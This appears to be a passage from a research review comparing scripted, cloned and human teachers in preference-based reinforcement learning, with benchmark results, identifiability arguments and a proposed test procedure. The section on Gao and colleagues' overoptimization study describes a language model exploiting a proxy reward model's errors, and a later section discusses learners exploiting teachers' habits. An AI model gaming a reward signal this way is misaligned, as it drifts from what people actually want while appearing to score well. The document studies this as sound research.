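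This change of order depends on a single data set for the hopping robot, where results varied by about 30 to 40 points between training runs. Without it, the order is the same with both teachers, and the transformer comes first. The two teachers agree on the best model in six of the 12 data sets and tie in a seventh, compared with four expected by chance. The study is therefore better evidence about the size of the scores than about the order. The two older models scored much lower with human teachers than with the scripted one, while the transformer scored only slightly lower.

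A likely reason is that the scripted teacher computes its answers as the step-by-step model assumes, by adding up the rewards for each moment with equal weight. Tests with this teacher therefore cannot reveal errors caused by that assumption. The human answers violate it, for instance when a fall matters more to a person than the distance covered before it.

### A hundred crowd workers

Kim and colleagues, who were experts in robotics and knew the tasks, gave the human answers themselves. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, recruited about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. Yuan, Hao and colleagues combined two reward models (step-by-step and transformer) with three algorithms that learn from recorded behavior (IQL, CQL and TD3BC). The table shows the average scores of the six combinations over nine data sets of simulated robots running,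 hopping and walking.

| Method | Scripted answers | Rank | Crowd answers | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, step-by-step | 74.8 | 1 | 51.9 | 5 |
| IQL, step-by-step | 73.7 | 2 | 73.3 | 1 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 | 3 | 69.1 | 3 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 | 4 | 71.8 | 2 |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 | 5 | 55.7 | 4 |
| CQL, step-by-step | 50.9 | 6 | 50.1 | 6 |

The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.37, which a random order of six methods would reach about a quarter of the time. A researcher who relied on the scripted teacher would have chosen the method that came fifth with people. But the two IQL methods scored almost the same with both kinds of answer, so most of the disagreement comes from TD3BC. The step-by-step version of TD3BC was very unstable with crowd answers. Each score also averages only three training runs.

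The rankings agreed much better in the other two groups of tasks, with rank correlations of 0.89 for mazes and 0.94 for a robot hand. The algorithms' scores differed greatly in those groups. With the robot hand, for example, TD3BC scored below 6 whichever answers it learned from, while IQL scored around 50. As in the Overcooked comparisons, including a clearly weak method makes a high correlation easy to reach.

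Agents sometimes learn better from human answers than from scripted ones. In each of five Atari games, the same algorithm did better with crowd answers, though the margin was small in three of the games. In Breakout it scored 33.5, compared with 3.0 with scripted answers. In three driving tasks, the average success rate was 71 percent with crowd answers and 63 percent with scripted ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people judge a clip as a whole, while the scripted teacher's judgments are short-sighted.

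Several other studies compare scripted and human teachers for fewer methods. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one method's average score was 78.6 with scripted answers and 75.5 with human ones, but on one walking task it fell from 108.1 to 90.8. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that two methods did about equally well with either teacher, while a third did much worse with the scripted one. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports only a small gap between learning from human and simulated ratings of single clips, although people often gave different ratings to clips with similar rewards.

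### Which questions to ask

Researchers can also use a scripted teacher to choose a learner's settings, such as which pairs of clips to ask about. In B-Pref, the four-legged robot learned best when the learner asked about the pairs it was most uncertain about, even though the teacher rated more of those pairs as equal.

Seeking informative questions could backfire with people. *S-EPOA* (2024) asked people to compare clips and found that their answers matched the true reward less often when the clips were closer in reward. It argues that a learner that seeks informative questions tends to pick pairs that people find hard to tell apart. Scripted teachers that use the noisy formula are also less reliable on close calls, but perfect and mistaken teachers are not.

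The one direct check with people supported the scripted result. Yuan and colleagues trained IQL with 100 crowdsourced answers per data set. Choosing pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed gave 64 points in a maze task and 63 in a hopping task, against 47 and 43 for random pairs. The check covered only two data sets with three runs each, but it shows that a scripted teacher can mispredict people's answers and still lead to a good design choice.

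### People who resemble the script

Many tests with "real human feedback" are closer to scripted tests than they appear. In *LEMUR* (2026), the two human teachers were the paper's authors, each following a written instruction to prefer fast or calm movement. The paper presents this as evidence of feasibility, not of how non-experts teach. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) recruited five volunteers but displayed each clip's total reward above the video "as a soft reference". A volunteer who picked the higher number would have given the same answers as the perfect scripted teacher.

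Yuan and colleagues also trained and screened their crowd workers, which brought their answers closer to those of experts. The workers saw five examples with explanations, and the researchers discarded answers from those who did badly on questions that experts had already answered. In a driving task, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98 percent. This is good practice for training a robot, but it removes the errors that a realistic teacher would make.

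*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) compared four users who each gave 48 answers per robot. Its method tolerated a user's errors unless fewer than 75 percent of the answers matched the true reward.

### Learned judges for language models

Developers of language models had a stronger reason to replace people with a learned model, because no program can compute the true reward for an answer. They fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

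In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of people and treated the scores of this "gold" model as the truth. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on comparisons labeled by the gold model, and then optimized a language model against a proxy. The gold score rose at first, then fell as the language model learned to exploit the proxy's errors.

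When the language model draws many answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gold score approximately follows

*R*(*d*) = *d* · (*a* − *b* · *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized and original models, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when *d* = 2 and is back to 0 when *d* = 4.

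The gold model is essentially a cloned teacher, and it let researchers measure an effect that would otherwise have required a huge number of human judgments. But the gold model and the proxies were the same kind of network, so they probably share some errors, like the two Overcooked clones of 2019. If both overrate long answers, for example, the gold score won't fall when the language model becomes long-winded.

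Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, checked a simulated judge against people. They prompted existing language models to compare answers, using several models and prompts to imitate differences between annotators. They also flipped 25 percent of the judgments at random to imitate human inconsistency. Training methods ranked almost the same with simulated feedback as with human feedback, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Without the random flips, the simulated judge didn't reproduce the overoptimization that appeared with human feedback.

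AlpacaFarm is a rare paired comparison with a strong result, but it concerns language models from 2023. Its judges are also not behavior clones, because they were prompted rather than fitted to people's answers.

### Random errors and steady bias

The 25 percent figure has since appeared in robotics, where *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites AlpacaFarm for it as a realistic rate of disagreement between human labelers, and tests its method with up to 40 percent wrong answers. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), which trains image generators, flips only 10 percent of its comparisons and describes this as roughly the typical rate of human disagreement about images.

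But the rate of disagreement alone doesn't determine what a learner learns. *ABC-Align* (2026) sets up a simple test in which the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, with weights *w*. Its biased teacher answers without noise but uses weights *w* + *μv*, where *v* is a random direction and *μ* sets the size of the bias.

In this setup, the biased teacher contradicts the true reward on a share of comparisons equal to the angle between the two sets of weights divided by 180 degrees. If *μv* is as long as *w* and at a right angle to it, the two sets of weights are 45 degrees apart and the teacher is wrong 25 percent of the time. A teacher that follows the true reward but flips 25 percent of its answers at random has the same error rate. With enough answers, a learner would recover the right weights, up to scale, from the random teacher, but the wrong ones from the biased teacher. A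 simulated judge can therefore match people's rate of disagreement and be far too easy or too hard to learn from.

More recent work often checks language-model judges one answer at a time. *Pref-GRPO* compares Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments of images with the majority vote of five people and reports strong overall agreement. It also reports how often the people agreed with one another, which is a sensible upper limit for the model's agreement with them. Agreement on single images doesn't show that a judge ranks image generators correctly, because its remaining errors could all favor the same generator.

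### Cloned teachers in robotics

Robotics seems to have no established benchmark in which a teacher fitted to human feedback answers a learner's questions. The closest studies each lack one part of this setup, but such work would be easy to miss because researchers have no common name for it.

*TREND* (2025) uses a vision-language model as a teacher for robot-arm tasks. The model receives images from two clips and a task description, then chooses one of the clips or reports no preference. Its choices can reflect things that a reward formula leaves out, but it was not fitted to the answers of the people it replaces. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) provides software that generates six types of simulated feedback, and notes that few earlier tools cover more than one type.

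Work on interventions, in which a person watches a robot and takes over when it does badly, comes closer. A simulated teacher in this setting needs a rule for when to step in and a policy for what to do then. *MILE* (2025) models the decision to step in as a noisy choice that depends on what the person would do and what they expect the robot to do. In its simulations, however, an expert policy makes the corrections in place of the person.

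*Q-OIL* (2026) tested such assumptions by recording eight people as they supervised a simulated robot in three tasks, over 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. People stepped in when the robot seemed to make slow progress, and their corrections were often far from optimal. An expert that takes over is therefore an unrealistically good teacher, and *Q-OIL* warns that methods tuned to an unrealistic human model may not work with real users. Researchers could use recordings like these to clone both when people step in and what they do.

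Any reward model fitted to human comparisons can be used to answer new ones by scoring both clips and picking one with the probability given by the noisy formula. Kim and colleagues' transformer and the reward models that Yuan and colleagues trained on crowd answers could both be used this way. Yuan and colleagues have also published human feedback for 30 tasks, covering about 15 million steps of behavior. Those answers have already passed the filters, so a teacher cloned from them would make fewer mistakes than the crowd did.

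## What a benchmark with cloned teachers would need

Studies with real users take time and money, and they are hard to reproduce because people get tired and learn as they go, according to the survey *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025). Scripted teachers already avoid these problems, and researchers can also set their accuracy, availability and knowledge, as in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A cloned teacher could add realism, including people's inconsistency. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists the lack of human-like simulated teachers as an open problem, because results with simulated teachers can differ from results with people.

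*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports such a difference. Its method learns what people want from a robot by asking them to compare pairs of motions, and it designs each pair to be as informative as possible. A rival method, which shows random motions in random surroundings, did about as well as CRED on a delivery task with ten simulated users. With 25 real people, the rewards the rival inferred had a median correlation of 0.57 with the intended ones, against 0.78 for CRED. People found the random motions hard to compare, while the simulated users calculated their answers without difficulty. The people also answered only six questions per task, fewer than the simulated users, so difficulty may not fully explain the gap. A clone could have revealed the problem, but only if its training data included equally confusing motions.

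Cloned teachers also have two problems that cloned game partners don't. First, a game has a score, but a clone of a teacher's choices doesn't include the reward behind them, so the benchmark has nothing to score a learner against. Second, people teach differently depending on how the learner is doing, so answers recorded with one learner may be wrong for another. In that case, the clone would need more rounds of data collection, which would add to its cost.

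### One choice rate, several rewards

Unlike B-Pref's script, a clone gives the researcher only answers, and several rewards can fit them. Suppose people compare two motions of a robot arm that differ only in speed, and pick the faster one 70 percent of the time. A good clone does the same. The noisy-choice formula, with a term added for habit, gives

*P*(faster) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*β* · Δ + *h*))),

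where Δ is how much more reward the faster motion earns, *β* is the noise parameter (higher means more consistent choices), and *h* is a habit of picking the faster clip, perhaps because it is less boring to watch. A probability of 70 percent requires *β* · Δ + *h* = ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and many combinations give that sum.

Now suppose the robot must decide whether to use the faster motion, which wears out its motor and so carries a penalty of 0.6 reward units.

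| What is true of people | *β* | Δ | *h* | Choice of faster motion | Value of faster motion after motor cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They want speed and choose noisily | 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 70% | +0.25 |
| They want speed less and choose more consistently | 2 | 0.42 | 0 | 70% | −0.18 |
| They don't care about speed but have a habit | any | 0 | 0.85 | 70% | −0.60 |

A learner that uses the faster motion is right in the first case and wrong in the other two, even though the clone is equally accurate in all three. Without the motor cost, the faster motion would be better in both of the first two cases, because doubling every reward doesn't change how the motions rank. The noise parameter matters once the robot has to weigh speed against something measured separately, such as the motor cost.

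Collecting more answers to the same question only confirms the 70 percent, but a different question may help. If the speed difference doubles and the reward grows in proportion, people who want speed should pick the faster motion 84 percent of the time. People choosing out of habit should still pick it 70 percent of the time, assuming the habit doesn't depend on the speed difference. A fourth possibility is that 70 of every 100 people always pick the faster motion and 30 always pick the slower one. Asking each person the same question several times would reveal this.

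Researchers could avoid the ambiguity by fitting a reward model to the answers with *β* = 1, then using it both to answer questions and to score learners. That would assume the first row of the table is true. If the third row were true instead, a learner that correctly worked out that people don't care about speed would lose points.

### When choices reveal a reward

The habit in the third row is a simple case of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behavior *π*, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*. An observer who knows *π* perfectly still has to split it into *p* and *R*. They prove that any reward at all is possible, given a suitable planner, and that three splits always work:

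- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces *π* regardless.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Watching the person in more situations doesn't rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't either, because these are among the simplest, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces them. A program that produces *π* needs only a few more steps to produce any of the three. A sensible account of a person must also specify the strength of each of their biases, which probably makes it longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward barely changes the length,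 so we can't use simplicity to tell what people want from its opposite.

The argument that sensible accounts are longer is qualitative, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Inferring a reward from people's choices requires an assumption about how they choose, which can't be derived from the choices themselves. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and a benchmark designer can too, but has to state them.

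Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which rewards remain possible under standard assumptions, such as perfect or noisy rationality, and how far real behavior can depart from each assumption before the inferred reward is wrong. They point out that these questions matter less if the goal is only to imitate someone. They still matter for a reward-learning benchmark, because it tests the ability to recover what people want.

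*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality hurt inference much more than the biases themselves did. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. Even a rough correction can help. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) simulated short-sighted teachers and got better results from their comparisons by fitting *β* than by assuming it was 1.

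Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a slightly wrong model of people can lead to a very wrong inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions and any set of recorded actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the learner's model but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers. They make this person much more likely to take exactly the recorded actions, but only if the person has one particular extreme reward. The recordings are then overwhelming evidence for that reward, but the learner can't detect this because its model leaves out the spikes in probability. The spikes are so narrow that they barely change the person's overall behavior.

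Real people are unlikely to differ from a model in this way. If the probability of each action changes smoothly enough with the reward, they prove that

average squared reward error ≤ (2/*c*) · *D*_KL(person ‖ model),

where *D*_KL is the average divergence between the person's choices and the model's, and *c* measures how sharply the evidence for a reward falls off as one moves away from the best-fitting value. Halving the model's error therefore halves the limit on the reward error. The proof assumes that exactly one reward fits the data best, which is not true in the 70 percent example, so it doesn't help a benchmark designer choose between the rows of the table.

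Their experiment with human data is probably the closest existing precedent for a cloned teacher with a known goal. Ten people, apparently including laboratory colleagues, played Lunar Lander with the landing pad in various places. The researchers cloned one policy from all the games and used it as the demonstrator, and the learner had to infer the pad's location. People tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect flying did worst, and its error fell steadily, with no sudden failures, as the researchers mixed more of the clone into its model of the demonstrator. The steady decline is the useful finding, since a small error is expected once the model matches the demonstrator exactly.

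### Giving people a goal

The researchers knew the pad's location because they had chosen it. Benchmark designers can likewise know the goal by telling the teachers what to teach. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) told participants to bring a robot's gripper close to a target while keeping it low and away from an obstacle. Tung and colleagues told people that a delivery robot should avoid asphalt roads, and represented this goal with a formula that subtracts 5 points per unit of distance on asphalt, 2 on grass, 0.1 on paving or concrete, and 1 per unit of path length. They scored each learner by how closely its inferred reward matched the formula.

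However, a person following a verbal instruction may not choose the route that the formula scores best. Take two routes of equal length, one with three units of grass and the other with one unit of asphalt and two of paving. Excluding path length, the formula deducts 6 points for the grass route and 5.2 for the asphalt route, so it favors asphalt. A person told to avoid asphalt would pick the grass, and a learner that understood this person perfectly would lose points. Tung and colleagues also suspect that some of their outliers came from people who didn't follow the instructions, and a clone would copy these people too.

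Economists have a stricter method. Smith (1976) set out induced value theory in *Experimental economics*. Experimenters pay participants according to a rule, so the experimenters know what each choice is worth to the participants. In Smith's example, each buyer in a market experiment gets a table of what the experimenter will pay them for each unit they buy. A teaching study could likewise show people the points formula and pay them according to how many points the trained robot earns.

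Assigned goals can also separate habit from noise. Suppose one group earns a point for teaching the faster arm motion and the other for teaching the slower one. The first group picks the faster clip 70 percent of the time, and the second picks it 40 percent of the time. Assuming the habit is equally strong in both groups, the log-odds of these rates give *β* + *h* = 0.85 and −*β* + *h* = −0.41, so *β* = 0.63 and *h* = 0.22.

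However, the recordings show people following instructions instead of pursuing their own wishes. In *Experimental methods*, a critical review of economists' practices, Gneezy (2026) writes that induced values make experiments controlled and repeatable, but warns that they can misrepresent behavior when the aim is to measure preferences. Payment adds a motive that may interact with the ones people already have. Someone paid to teach speed watches for speed, but at home they might also care about noise, or not know what they want until they have seen a few clips. The recordings would miss the inconsistency that comes from being unsure of one's own wishes, which is a serious loss because realistic inconsistency is the main reason to prefer a clone to a script.

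*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) proposes estimating a person's biases in tasks where their reward is known, then using those biases to infer their rewards in other tasks. Skalse and Abate report that the study found significant practical difficulties with learning biases. The approach also works only if people make the same errors when they follow instructions as when they pursue their own goals, which a benchmark would have to check.

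Studies of people's own preferences don't need a known reward if they ask participants to judge the result. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), ten people taught a robot their own preferences, watched what it had learned, and judged whether it matched what they had originally wanted. A clone trained on answers to comparisons can't make this judgment, so a benchmark for personal preferences will still need people to make it.

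### Feedback that depends on the learner

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. The workers rated every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). The dog's behavior was scripted. In the first two rounds, it walked through the green (bad), took a safe detour (alright) or took the shortest safe path (good). In the third round, every dog took the safe detour, so all the workers rated the same first step.

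| Behavior in the first two rounds | Average rating of the same step in round three |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Workers praised the step when it was an improvement and disapproved of it otherwise. A model that receives only the situation and the action can't represent this difference. The feedback predictor in *Human AI interaction loop training* (2020), an early learned teacher, takes only these inputs. If such a model were fitted to equal numbers of workers from the three groups, it would rate the step at −6.4 for every dog, including the one that had just improved.

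MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage,

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*),

where *Q* is the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *V* is the total to expect from the learner's usual behavior. If the detour is worth 6 points, a dog that usually earns 4 gets +2 for it, while a dog that usually earns 8 gets −2. Praise for a good action also fades as the learner adopts it. Earlier studies had seen trainers give less feedback over time, although fatigue could explain that too.

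This can change which learner scores best. Some algorithms treat feedback as a fixed judgment of an action, and MacGlashan and colleagues report a case in which such an algorithm unlearned a behavior when the praise faded. A clone that never reduced its praise for a good action would not cause this failure, so it would favor those algorithms over ones designed for real trainers.

The learner's true skill might not be enough input for the clone, because people respond to what they believe about the learner. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) models teachers who choose each example according to what they think the learner knows. The teachers in the paper significantly overestimate the learner's progress when the learner gives no feedback. A realistic clone would therefore need to receive what the teacher has seen so far.

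Comparisons of two clips may depend less on the learner than ratings do, since the person judges the clips against each other. But the clips show the learner's behavior, so a clone trained on one learner's clips may have to compare quite different clips from the next learner. How much people's answers to the same pair change as a robot improves seems to be an open question.

The sure remedy is to collect new answers for each learner. Tung and colleagues needed only six comparisons per task because their rewards had four or five unknown weights. Methods that learn a neural network reward need more, and Kim and colleagues used up to 1,000 comparisons per data set. With 1,000 comparisons, four tasks, five training runs and ten seconds per answer, one learner takes about 56 hours of human time, or $780 at $14 an hour. A team could afford that for a final comparison of ten methods, but not for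 everyday development, where it might try 50 versions of one method and need nearly 2,800 hours.

### A possible test procedure

No published study seems to have combined all the steps below. The procedure is this reference's synthesis of steps that researchers have tried separately.

| Step | Failure it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Give teachers a goal, stated in points | There is no reward to score learners against | The data show people following instructions |
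| Record teachers with several very different learners | The clone's answers suit only one learner | A new learner may be unlike all of them |
| Fit the teachers for tuning and for testing to different people | Learners profit from the quirks of the people in the test | Both sets share recruits, interface and network design |
| Keep several teachers instead of one average | The blended teacher resembles nobody | There are few answers per person, so each clone is less accurate |
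| Hide the test teachers on a server | Developers tune their learners to the test | An unrealistic teacher is still unrealistic |
| Run some of the learners with new people | The clones rank learners in the wrong order | Close rankings and untested learners remain uncertain |

Researchers can check the second step by leaving out one learner's recordings, fitting the clone to the rest, and testing whether it predicts the answers people gave that learner. If it doesn't, the benchmark's results are weak evidence about new methods.

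The 2019 Overcooked study split its recordings by game, but splitting the teachers by person is stricter. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) is a precedent for using several teachers. It uses a pool of simulated annotators that make random errors during training but not during evaluation.

The choice of simulated person can change scores by more than the differences a benchmark is meant to detect. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) tested one assistant in the same 90 episodes of a cooking simulation, changing only the language model that played the user. The assistant succeeded within the time limit in 28.9 percent of episodes with one user model, 23.3 and 21.1 percent with two others, and 2.2 percent with the fourth. These users were prompted models, not clones, but the choice of clone probably matters too. A benchmark should therefore publish each learner's score with every teacher, because an average would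 hide cases where one learner does best with careful teachers and another with hasty ones.

Hiding the teachers protects a reward-learning benchmark less than it protects the Hanabi challenge, because a reward learner must question its teacher many times to model the answers. The benchmark should therefore limit the number of questions and score the learner against the assigned goal, never by the teacher's approval. Exploiting a teacher's habits would then raise the score only if it also brought the learner closer to the goal.

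The last step can also follow *AlpacaFarm*, which tuned methods on simulated preferences, retrained some of the models on human preferences using the ranges of settings found in simulation, and compared the two rankings. A reward-learning benchmark could do this with six learners for about 330 hours of human time, by the estimate above. The six should include the learners that rank best and worst with the clones and several from the middle. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should choose the learners and decide what rank correlation would count as agreement. Testing only the winner would show whether it works with people, but not whether it is better than the others.

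### When a script is the better tool

A scripted teacher is better than a clone for studying a single known fault. To find out whether a learner copes with short-sighted teachers, a researcher can run B-Pref's script at several levels of short-sightedness and see where the learner fails. A clone mixes short-sightedness with habit, inattention and its own fitting errors, and the researcher can't vary one of them alone. *Human irrationality* could measure the effect of each bias because it simulated them one at a time.

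Scripts are also enough for early checks. If a learner can't recover a reward from a perfect scripted teacher, there is no need to test it with a clone. In some tasks, a script is about as informative as people. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, four people without a robotics background taught the method several robot-arm tasks. At opening a door, the method scored 85.6 with their answers and 84.0 with scripted ones. At opening a drawer, it scored 70.4 with their answers and 71.2 with scripted ones. These differences are far smaller than the variation between training runs.

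Before building a clone, a researcher can judge whether it is worthwhile by comparing a few hundred human answers with the script's. If the disagreements are spread evenly across clips, adding random errors to the script is probably enough. If they cluster on certain clips, like those of the flipped robot in Kim and colleagues' maze, random errors can't reproduce them, and the researcher needs a better reward formula or a clone.
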